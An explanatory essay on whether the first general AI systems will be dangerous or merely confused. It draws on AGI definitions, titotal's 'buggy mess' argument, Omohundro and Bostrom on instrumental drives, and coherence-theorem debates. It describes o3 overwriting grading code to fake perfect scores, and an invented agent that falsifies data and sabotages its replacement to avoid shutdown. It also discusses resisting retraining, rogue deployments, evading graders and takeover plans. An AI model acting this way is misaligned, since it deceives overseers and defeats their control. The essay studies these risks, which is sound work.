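# Will the First General AI Systems Be Dangerous or Merely Confused?

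## What do "dangerous" and "merely confused" mean for an early general AI?

General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work a person can do, including work it wasn't specifically trained to do. Early systems are the first that people could reasonably call general, including versions that a developer tested but never released. People who expect general AI disagree about how early systems will behave. Some expect erratic machines that fail at anything ambitious, others expect machines competent enough to do serious harm, and many expect something in between. This disagreement matters for planning because a clumsy first generation would give developers and governments practice on failures they can survive, while a competent one might not.

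Whether an early general AI is dangerous and whether it is confused are separate questions, and a system can be both. Keeping them apart requires defining some terms, starting with the most contested one.

### Do the systems of 2026 already count as general?

Published definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead measures AI against a well-educated adult. It divides human thinking into ten equally weighted abilities and scores them with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have outperformed both, but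 this uneven profile explains much of the dispute that followed.

Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that breadth and skill differ. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they look for breadth across many fields and depth in each. They don't require a machine to be perfect or to master everything, because no human is perfect or masters everything. They also don't think a machine's fabrications disqualify it, since people have false memories. Industry leaders have made bolder claims with less argument. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September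 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch, takes the other side. His bar for general AI is a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judged the model "almost" there. It found an open question in entrepreneurship research, gathered the data and wrote a paper he rated above typical second-year doctoral work. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. When he had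 it build a literature course, it did not catch its own lapses of taste.

The two camps agree on most of the facts but disagree about how uneven a system's abilities can be before it stops counting as "general". Danger can be assessed without settling that disagreement. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, points out that a system unable to write poetry or bake bagels can still be a threat if it plans well and remembers enough. The record of the systems of 2026 is direct evidence about early general AI if those systems count as general, and nearly as good evidence if they are only its immediate predecessors.

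### Agents, misaligned aims and reward hacking

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to act over many steps with little human direction. If someone asks about a trip to Lisbon, a chatbot suggests flights, while an agent with a browser and a payment card compares them, buys a ticket and puts it in the calendar. Most of the worry about early systems concerns agents, because a person has to act on a chatbot's mistaken answer before anything happens.

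A misaligned system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard small example. Researchers trained an agent on game levels in which a coin always lay in the same place, and the agent learned to go there. When they moved the coin, the agent still played skillfully, but it used that skill to reach the old spot and ignored the coin.

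Some writers use "misaligned" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any tendency to behave in ways that conflict with human intentions, so it counts an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack him. But one such message is weak evidence that the chatbot had an aim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for systems that pursue unintended objectives, and only this narrower sense separates a misaligned system from an unreliable one.

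Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) collects cases from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In one, OpenAI's model o3 was given a competitive-programming problem. It replaced the grading code with code that always returned a perfect mark, then submitted a trivial program. The agent in the coin game learned something else even though its reward was right, whereas o3 exploited a score that failed to capture what people wanted. Both systems acted competently, though a person who saw only the bad result might have called them confused.

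### Two questions and four combinations

We can ask whether an early system steadily pursues something its makers did not intend, and whether it can bring about what it attempts. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an AI's capabilities and its propensity to use them against human intentions, and they hold that people would lose control of a system only if both were present. Uuk and colleagues also make this distinction but mostly study capabilities, partly because research on propensities is sparse. There is therefore much more evidence about ability than about aim, which is a reason to distrust confident statements about what early systems will be "trying" to do.

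*Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, an online essay, sorts systems in a related way, by purposefulness and intelligence. Purposefulness alone doesn't settle the question of aim, because a system that steadily pursues what its makers intended is purposeful and welcome. The question is whether a system steadily pursues an aim its makers did not intend. If it doesn't, it may be well behaved, it may have no stable aim, or it may have the right aim but false beliefs about the world. "Confused" means acting on false beliefs or in ways that serve no steady aim, as in the last two cases. A system that cannot achieve what it is trying to do is ineffectual, which is a separate defect.

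Take an invented agent that manages stock for a medicine wholesaler. Its makers want it to keep pharmacies supplied and to waste little.

Suppose first that the AI is capable and that training has left it with a persistent drive to keep the recorded waste figure low, whatever happens to the medicines. It rewrites expiry dates in the database. When it finds that a planned replacement would expose the true figure, it feeds the replacement bad test data and stays in use for months. Most people who call an AI dangerous have in mind this combination of an unintended aim and real ability.

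If the agent had the same drive but lacked the skill, it might try to rewrite the expiry dates from an account without permission to do so and write its plan in a log the whole office can read. A supervisor would shut it down the same afternoon. An attempt like this is a warning shot, a failure short of catastrophe that shows people a danger, provided that somebody reads the log and understands it.

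In another version, the agent is skilled and has no hidden drive, but it misreads one column of a supplier's price list, mistaking cases for single units. It negotiates a discount on cough syrup and pays on time. It clears the refrigerated shelves to make room for the enormous delivery and cancels the insulin order to free up money. It carries out every step successfully, and pharmacies across the region run out of insulin. The agent is both confused and dangerous, and looking for misaligned goals would not have revealed the danger.

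The agent with neither the drive nor the skill is the only one of these that is "merely" confused. It orders the same box of plasters three times, forgets which supplier it was writing to, and stalls.

Real systems will not fit neatly into one of these cases. An agent may be good at coding and hopeless at dealing with suppliers, or pursue a goal for an hour and lose it by evening. Observers will also struggle to tell which case they are seeing. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal often looks like plain failure, which makes it hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. If the stock agent had been bad enough at pursuing its waste figure, its managers might have blamed a software fault.

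Progress in competence can make an AI less confused but more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why with an agent that plans using two internal parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions prevent many blunders, but if the ratings are skewed, better predictions also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong result. An agent that tries to tamper but fails for lack of permissions may need only one improvement to succeed, and ordinary work on competence can provide it.

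The 2023 review replies that developers are unlikely to deploy a system if a badly wrong goal spoils its performance. This helps filter out obvious cases, but it does much less to catch a system whose goal differs from the intended one only where nobody checks, because such a system performs well in tests. It also doesn't cover systems that a developer runs on its own machines before deciding on a release.

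### Degrees of harm

People use "dangerous" for anything from a deleted file to the end of human control, so the term also needs a scale, and four levels are enough.

| Degree | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | People lose time or a little money and can easily undo the result | An agent books the wrong hotel |
| Local damage | One person, firm or agency suffers a real loss, and ordinary measures stop it | An agent erases a clinic's appointment records |
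| Large accident | Many people or organisations suffer serious harm, which others can contain only with difficulty and at great cost | An agent's faulty commands leave a region without power for a week |
| Takeover | AI systems gain control that people cannot take back | AI systems run the grid, the networks and the weapons, and nobody can switch them off |

The scale adapts one from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which ranks events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Its lowest class, "deviation", covers both nuisance and local damage, and would include a real case in which a coding system wiped a production database after being told explicitly to change nothing. Its "bounded" class corresponds to large accidents, and its "strict" class is for permanent and total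 catastrophe, chiefly extinction. Takeover is a slightly wider category than "strict", because people could survive it and still be unable to regain control.

Stix and colleagues set the border between the lower classes at $1.4 billion in losses, a threshold they take from a US government risk assessment and adjust for inflation. Money is a rough guide, since a dosing error that killed forty patients might cost far less and still be a large accident. They also use one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so the two measures are less separate than they look.

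Their search of 130 works found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, more than twenty times their border, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction. Writers on the subject have described catastrophe in detail but written much less about the degrees of harm that agents already cause.

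How high a failure ranks on the scale depends on the AI's surroundings as well as on the AI itself. Bengio and colleagues list three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. The insulin agent did regional damage because somebody had given it access to the bank account and the authority to cancel orders. With read-only access, the same misreading would have led only to a mistaken memo.

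### Why "the first system" misleads

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. Each copy gets its own instructions and builds up its own record of the work, so "an early general AI" may not be a single machine with one temperament. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* distinguishes local purpose, in which a single copy pursues its own task, from global purpose, in which copies share a drive across users and situations. While global purpose is weak, people can set some copies to guard against others. The essay argues that shared memory, delegation between copies and learning after release should all strengthen global purpose, but it reports no experiment to support this.

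Copies of a model can also make the same mistake without any contact. If a thousand clerks read that price list, most would read it correctly and the rest would misread it in different ways, but a thousand copies of one model might all mistake cases for units at once. One way to measure how often errors repeat like this is error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies from run to run.

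A behaviour that is rare in any single run can become likely to appear at least once across many runs. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across one suite of tasks. If a behaviour has probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.007, that chance is about 50% for a hundred runs and 99.9% for a thousand. The real rate differs from task to task, so these figures are only an illustration, but a developer's agents do far more than a thousand runs. A rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, could begin with only a handful of copies.

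Several companies train models at this level, and each produces a series of test versions before a release. The public sees the strongest ones late or never. When OpenAI disclosed its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, people were arguing over GPT-6 Astra, but a more capable internal model had found the proof. AGI Society sensibly concluded that abilities spread over several systems are not the abilities of any one of them. Temperament also varies between systems, so one developer's bumbling agent is weak evidence about how the next version from the same laboratory will behave, and weaker evidence still about a rival's agent.

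## Why might the first general AI systems be ineffectual?

People who expect early systems to fail harmlessly usually argue that researchers will have to build weak general AI before strong general AI, and can watch the weak systems, take them apart and learn from them. Ben Goertzel, who has helped organise AGI as a research field since the 2000s, argued this in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), a reply to the research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had held the title of director of research there and was still an adviser.

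### Goertzel's answer to the "Scary Idea"

The "Scary Idea" was Goertzel's name for the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race by accident. He could find no clear argument for it in print, so he assembled one from claims he had often heard:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
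- Human values are so complex and fragile that a rough copy of them would soon drift into something with no respect for the original.
- A machine that reaches a certain intelligence is fairly likely to improve itself enormously, too fast for anyone to stop it. This is called a hard takeoff.
- A hard takeoff that starts from anything less than a provably friendly design will probably go badly for people.

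Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible but doubted the rest. He thought a sudden takeoff was very unlikely until some system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. Along the way, people could build what he called early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study the ethics and thinking of these systems and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everything else.

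Early systems could be intelligent and still fit this argument, as long as they stay too weak to do irreparable harm until someone has learned from them and acted on the lesson. They could still be dangerous in human hands. Goertzel worried much more about "nasty humans" using early-stage AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs, and a system far too weak to take over might be very useful to such people.

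Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, partly because he expected any general intelligence running on realistic hardware to be somewhat unpredictable. This weakens his plan, because good behaviour in a toddler AGI is limited reassurance if the grown system is unpredictable. He had a stake in the question, since he was building his own AGI project and commenters had accused him of endangering everyone. He has remained an optimist, and Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* presents him as an advocate of decentralised acceleration.

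Since 2010, AI has progressed through a long series of models that researchers could test, much as Goertzel expected, but the abilities arrived in a different order. Scientists' helpers came before robot butlers, and a model can now do research mathematics although no machine can yet reliably run a household. The label "early-stage" has therefore turned out to be a poor guide to which abilities a system will lack.

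### Flaws that nobody has a reason to fix

Goertzel explained why people might have time to study early systems, but he said less about why a hostile one would fail if it attacked. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, addressed that question by arguing that the first AGI will be a buggy mess.

If a trait is shared by all complex software and by all people and animals, titotal thinks we should expect it in a general AI until someone gives a very good reason not to. Flaws are one such trait, since large programs ship with bugs and clever people hold absurd beliefs.

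Development then removes only the flaws that hurt a system at its job, because those produce bad results that the developers, or the training process itself, will correct. titotal compares the flaws that survive to the wild conspiracy theories of the chess champion Bobby Fischer, which did his chess no harm. Similarly, nobody will debug the geopolitical skills of an AI built to make paperclips. Since no developer gives an AI the task of conquering the world and scores the result, titotal expects early systems to be bad at it.

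titotal argues that an AI system trying to repair its own flaws would be using a flawed mind to do it, and imagines a reasoner that is almost certain the Earth is flat. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, shows that enough evidence can overcome extreme confidence. Suppose the reasoner starts with odds of a billion to one against a round Earth, and each new observation is ten times likelier on a round Earth than on a flat one. Nine independent observations bring the odds to even, and three more bring them to a thousand to one in favour. But if the reasoner judges each observation to be just as likely under a conspiracy to hide a flat Earth, the odds never move. titotal expects such a mind to respond to new evidence with ever more elaborate conspiracy theories.

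Current AI is uneven. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a school problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers from Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant remarks like this. Newer models are much better at mathematics but still have odd gaps elsewhere. As late as July 2026, the best language models still lost some chess games by attempting illegal moves, which hardly anyone who has learned the rules would do.

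The safety implications of unevenness are harder to determine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that we should expect even the most capable systems to fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, so a silly error does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. They also argue that a brilliant score on an IQ test doesn't establish broad ability. The illegal chess move is therefore very weak evidence about whether the same model can break into a server.

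*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses the chess evidence to argue against titotal. Stockfish, a chess program, easily beats every human player, yet in certain positions it counts its extra pieces as an advantage when a beginner can see that they will never produce a win. Its thousands of contributors have almost certainly tried to fix this. Since Stockfish wins despite the weakness, the essay concludes that an AI need not beat people at everything to take over. That is right, but Stockfish wins because an opponent can rarely steer a game into one of its blind spots. Titotal and his critics disagree about whether an AI attempting a takeover could steer around its own blind spots.

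### Attempting and succeeding

titotal's central claim is that two thresholds lie far apart. Above the lower one, a system is intelligent and reliable enough to escape its developers' control and try to attack. Above the higher one, it could actually defeat humanity. titotal thinks the higher threshold is much, much further up, so a great many AI versions should pass the lower one and fall short of the other. People would meet those versions first, and could study them or use them against later ones.

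The higher threshold is set so far up because takeover is a long plan with steps nobody can practise. titotal compares it to a backflip. A perfect reasoner in a robot body, given every manual on backflips ever written, would still probably fall over the first time. There is likewise no training data for running a secret global conspiracy.

More thinking can't always replace the missing practice, and titotal gives an example from physics. The Schrödinger equation governs how electrons behave, and solving it exactly by computer means storing a number for every possible arrangement of the particles. With a crude grid of ten points along each of three directions, a single electron needs a thousand numbers. Three water molecules have 30 electrons and need 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations and test by experiment whether they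 are good enough. titotal uses this to challenge a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI catastrophe, in which an AI designs proteins that build a tiny factory when someone mixes them in a beaker. If the design needs repeated laboratory trials, the plan takes longer, more can go wrong by chance, and people have more opportunities to notice.

Other steps fail because the AI lacks the right information. titotal gives the example of guessing a stranger's password on the first try from a log of their chats. No amount of intelligence is enough if the log contains no clue to the password.

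An AI's chance of completing a plan depends heavily on whether it can retry failed steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If one failure exposes the plan, the chance of completing it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the AI can retry each step once without being noticed, its chance per step rises to 99% and its chance of completing the plan to about 90%. The figures are invented and real steps are not independent, but they show that the disagreement is over whether an AI can fail without exposing its plan. A mistake that looks like an ordinary software fault barely sets back a hostile AI, while one that reveals its intentions may end the attempt. titotal's argument is therefore strongest where people are watching and know what to look for.

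An AI that fails to take over could still do terrible harm. In one of titotal's examples, a flawed rogue AI kills ten million people before anyone stops it, after which governments tighten security and fund safety research. titotal accepts that there may be much death and destruction on the path to safety, and predicts only that humanity will probably avoid extinction.

Second, bugs can spoil a system's aims as easily as its abilities. Writers on AI risk have argued about this for years. One predicted that a first self-improving AI would almost certainly crash, and that many mentally crippled ones would come before a dangerous one. Another replied that if the code were that buggy, the first version to work would almost certainly not be friendly. titotal accepts that perfect alignment and perfect rationality are both out of reach, but hopes that imperfect rationality will give people enough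 breathing room to make alignment good enough.

### How long would the gap last?

titotal's critics mostly grant that a gap exists and doubt that it is wide. One of them agreed that the first version will be a buggy mess but thought that the first version able to do anything much will already have had enough debugging to be a threat. Developers do not stop at version one, and a couple of years of fixes may pass before anyone recognises the problem.

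titotal's reply has two parts. If even an early test build is intelligent enough to escape, then early test builds will be the first to attack, and they will be bad at it. And developers debug a finished product only for the work they sell it to do. The first part assumes that a system strong enough to try will try, when a more patient one might wait until it was likely to succeed. Whether flawed systems would attack too early is a large question in itself. The second part depends on how narrow the work is.

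Other critics pointed to the speed of AI progress. In Go, programs went from beating some good players to beating the best in the world within months. Yudkowsky cites the same history in *AGI Ruin*. DeepMind's program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. People who expected machines to stall at human level, because they would have no better player to learn from, were wrong about Go. If general ability develops the same way, the period between clumsy systems and overwhelming ones could be too short for anyone to learn from it.

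titotal answers that Go is a special case. A program can play millions of games against itself at machine speed, and the rules settle who won. Driving is different. A car has to cope with freak events, and experience of those accumulates in human time, on real roads. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, has described the work as a march of nines: going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much effort as reaching 90% did, and so does each nine after that. By his estimate Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. titotal expects most of the tasks in a takeover to resemble driving.

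The comparison is a good one, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Driverless taxis arrived years late, but they now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Slow learning delays competence but doesn't prevent it. An attacker may also not need to be as reliable as a taxi company, which has to be right on almost every trip. An AI that has many copies and can easily retry might need to be right only once. Some tasks also fall between Go and driving. DeepMind's AlphaStar could compete with top players of the video game StarCraft II, but the game was too complex for it to learn from scratch, so it started from a large collection of human matches.

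The strongest objection to the idea that the first general AI systems would be ineffectual is that they could learn the skills they lack. Intelligent people don't need a course in every subject; they find books and work out what they need. By definition, a general AI can do most kinds of intellectual work it wasn't trained for, and there is no obvious reason conquest would be an exception. A partial defence is that a general AI might have a lasting weakness at long-range planning or dealing with people, just as plenty of brilliant people never become good at judging social situations. But this is a guess about which weakness would last, and the weakness would protect people only if the AI needed that skill to take over.

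A system that knows its own flaws could also plan around them. One critic expected training across many fields to reward an accurate picture of the world, including the AI's own shortcomings. Such an AI would avoid any plan that required a backflip it couldn't do, or persuade someone to train it to do backflips. It might patiently gather money and influence through ordinary business until it no longer needed the risky step. titotal agreed that building up wealth and power through a company or small country that thinks it controls the AI was far more plausible than a plan involving proteins in a beaker. But because the slower plan depends on many unpredictable people, titotal thinks it would contain steps like the backflip whatever the AI does, and that other AI systems would be around by the time it was ready.

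### What the models of 2026 have changed

In 2023, titotal suspected that general AI was at least decades away and expected specialised systems to outperform general ones, just as a relay team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner will always beat the best triathlete. In this view, a general AI would be a modest manager that assigns tasks to specialised systems and has no great talent for scheming.

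Specialized systems still beat general ones at some tasks, such as chess, but the premise that general systems would stay weak has held up poorly. Companies have put enormous effort into training single models on almost everything people write, and then training them further on code, mathematics and tool use. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and later models are stronger still. An agent can also use specialized systems. A model that makes illegal chess moves on its own can install the chess engine Stockfish and play its moves, so a model's weaknesses without tools overstate its weaknesses with them.

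The claim that nobody trains an AI for conquest is still literally true, but broad training has weakened it as an argument. As a critic of titotal noted, customers want AI systems that can plan strategy, get people to cooperate, find security holes, do research and run large organisations. Running a multinational company has much more in common with taking control of people than Fischer's chess had with his politics. Developers have a commercial reason to fix flaws in these areas, so "outside the job" now covers far less than it would for an AI built to make paperclips.

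titotal's distinction between Go and driving has held up better, and it helps explain which abilities came first. A computer can check a proof or run a program and report at once whether it works, so in mathematics and coding a model can practise at something close to machine speed. That is how an unreleased OpenAI model could come up with a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem while a leading public model could not keep a research paper to a sensible length. No automatic test tells a writer when to stop. But hacking belongs largely with the checkable skills, because an attempted break-in either works or doesn't, and so an early system may be much better at getting out of its developer's computers than at anything it would have to do next. That fits titotal's picture of a low threshold for trying and a high one for succeeding, though with a stronger attacker at the low end than titotal had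 in mind.

An AI still could not rehearse a secret campaign against all of humanity, and better reasoning would not replace experiments that have to be done in a laboratory. People also still own the buildings, chips and power supply, and can delete a model they distrust. One of titotal's allies adds that an AI's strength relative to its rivals matters more than its absolute strength, so a rogue system would have to outdo people who have AI systems of their own. This protects people only while those other systems are on their side, and many of them may be copies of the same model.

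Nobody has measured how much more capable an AI would have to be to succeed at a takeover than to attempt one. titotal illustrated the gap with a story in which each new AI has a one in a million chance of being friendly and a one in a billion chance of being able to take over, which would give people an almost endless run of failed attacks to learn from. The odds are invented, and the story keeps them the same for every AI. Developers build each model to be more capable than the last, so the chance of a successful takeover would rise. If it took ten years to get from a system that can try to one that can succeed, governments and companies could learn a great deal from the failures in between, but if it took ten weeks, they might not finish investigating the first one.

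## Why might the first general AI systems be dangerous from the start?

titotal expects the first rogue AIs to fail, but he takes for granted that some of them will try. The usual explanation of why an AI would try involves no hatred of people and no malfunction. It rests on the fact that a capable agent with an ordinary goal can often get further by holding on to things that people might want to take away, such as power, money and access.

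### Why a chess robot would resist the off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play without power, so if it chooses its actions by how much good chess they lead to, it will choose ones that keep it running, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that his nine-year-old nephew followed this logic easily, while adults at his lectures had stood up and shouted at him about it.

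The robot also needs computing power, and it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, as *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds. Copies on other machines would make losing any one copy less serious. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference speech, Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Designers can therefore counteract them, but they have to do so deliberately.

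The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the chess robot example in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He separates an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which help it achieve the final ones. A final goal can be almost anything, such as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. But a sand counter and a pi calculator would both get further if they stayed in operation, reasoned better and had more computers. Bostrom calls this overlap instrumental convergence.

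An AI system would also be better able to achieve its final goal if it kept that goal. For example, a system whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi would stop producing them if developers retrained it to do something else. It therefore has a reason to avoid retraining, which is one of the main ways developers correct a model. Modest goals don't necessarily make a system safe. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips can never be certain it counted correctly, so if extra computers cost it nothing, it has a reason to keep acquiring them to check again.

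Bostrom was mostly discussing a superintelligence, a system that reasons far better than any human, and the caveats to his argument matter more for an early system. An agent has to notice an instrumental reason before it can act on it. If it can't gather resources easily, or has rivals about as strong as itself, gathering more may not be worth the effort. Those conditions probably describe the first general systems quite well.

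In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that an agent's reasons to seek control depend on how hard control is to get. She has goals, such as finding some good romance, and controlling the universe would help if it took no effort. But it would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. Takeover may be easier for an AI, but nobody knows how much easier. The agent's time horizon matters too. A chess player who cares only about winning the current timed game shouldn't spend the hour raising money for lessons.

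The argument from instrumental goals gives more reason to expect small misdeeds from an early system than takeover. An agent with a week-long assignment has a reason to hold on to its passwords, get extra computing time and keep running until the work is done. Takeover would be very hard and would add little to its chance of finishing on time. That could change if the agent had a longer-lasting aim or found an easy way to take over.

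### Does a capable agent have to become consistent?

An agent acts on instrumental reasons only if it pursues its goals fairly consistently. If it favours one outcome in the morning and the opposite in the afternoon, it may never accomplish anything. The standard argument that capable agents will become consistent is that inconsistency makes them lose something they value.

In Omohundro's example, an agent prefers New York to Chicago, Memphis to New York, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in Chicago with $1,000 and will pay $50 for any move to a city it prefers. It pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, and now has $850. By its own standards, every trip was an improvement. After twenty trips it is in Memphis with no money. Economists call this a money pump, because a travel agent who noticed the cycle could keep selling the agent tickets until its money ran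 out.

The losses stop when the agent gives up one of the three preferences. If it no longer prefers Chicago to Memphis, it makes two trips and stays in Memphis with $900. Its preferences then fit a numerical scale, with Memphis at 3, New York at 2 and Chicago at 1. No scale could fit its old preferences, because Memphis would have to score higher than New York, New York higher than Chicago, and Chicago higher than Memphis.

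Economists call such a score utility. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent can maximise expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each action, and picking the action with the highest total. Omohundro said that any agent must behave as if it does this or be open to exploitation. Competition removes only the irrationalities that competitors already exploit, he said, but an AI that can modify itself would look for all of its irrationalities in advance. Later writers on AI risk said that "coherence theorems" prove this. If they are right, very capable systems will act like single-minded maximisers, and the reasoning about the chess robot will fully apply to them.

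The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which he signed EJT, he went through the results that people usually cite. The best known comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

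- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it prefers a lottery ticket with some chance of A to an otherwise identical ticket with the same chance of B.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when A is likely enough, and worse than B when C is likely enough.

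The money pump is a separate argument for accepting the theorem's conditions, and it needs its own assumptions. The agent that circled three cities violated transitivity, but Thornley focuses on completeness, which sounds too obvious to need an argument. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But the dollar may well not change their mind, in which case their preferences have a gap and no utility scale can represent them.

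A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar. Having no preference either way, it swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. The agent can protect itself by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, it refuses the bare egg and keeps the album. Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. So an agent can avoid being exploited this way without being a maximiser.

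Defenders answer that they never needed such a strong theorem. They claim only that an agent that avoids a particular kind of self-defeating choice must be consistent in a corresponding way, and the three cities are a fair example of this.

A utility scale may also reveal very little about an agent. In the Alignment Forum post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. If every possible history of the world in which the robot twitches scores 1 and every other history scores 0, the robot is a perfect maximiser, even though it never seeks power. The theorems become informative only if the scale has to be about things such as money or territory, and it must then be shown that the AI in question cares about those things.

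Grace accepts that inconsistency creates some pressure to change, but she points out that this pressure is limited, that nobody has measured its strength, and that it may not even push in a useful direction. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges is causing trouble and lowers them to the level of pears. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. Bostrom also allows that an agent with some inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker.

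Since exact maximising takes an impossible amount of calculation, Grace calls every real goal-seeker, from a thermostat to a person, a pseudo-agent. She imagines an economy full of them. One makes forecasts and strategic plans like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never considers manipulating everybody's brain, because its makers didn't build that pattern of behaviour into it. A commenter replied that an AI acting as the best possible investor will make more money than one acting like a human investor, so competition will favour the first. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argue more generally in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022) that her objections either already have answers or disappear when the case for risk is restated slightly.

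An agent can do a great deal of damage without being a maximiser, so early systems could be dangerous even though the critics are right that no theorem forces them to become maximisers. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* observes that people pursue goals energetically while contradicting themselves. Some of these people have commanded armies. To do serious damage, an early system needs only enough consistency to finish what it has started.

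### What training keeps

Developers push models towards that kind of steadiness more reliably, because they keep the versions that finish hard tasks and drop the ones that don't. Long tasks make this selection stricter. Suppose, with invented rates, that one version loses track of what it is doing on 2% of steps and another on 0.2%, and that a single lapse ruins the job. On five-step tasks they succeed about 90% and 99% of the time, but on fifty-step tasks they succeed about 36% and 90% of the time. Any company that wants to sell agents for day-long work will choose the second version. Hopelessly confused versions exist mostly in the laboratory, and customers rarely encounter them.

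An agent penalised for taking a forbidden shortcut might also learn the wrong lesson, avoiding the shortcut only where graders could notice instead of everywhere. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First* expects the pressure to be competent to favour this wrong lesson, and proposes a game to test whether researchers can prevent it. The agent loses points for forbidden acts within sight of a watchtower. The researchers then place treasure out of the towers' sight, where the agent can reach it only through a forbidden act. They have to produce an agent that leaves the treasure alone, using only training data from within the towers' view. The essay gives no results, and the game would be much simpler than a real setting such as an office network.

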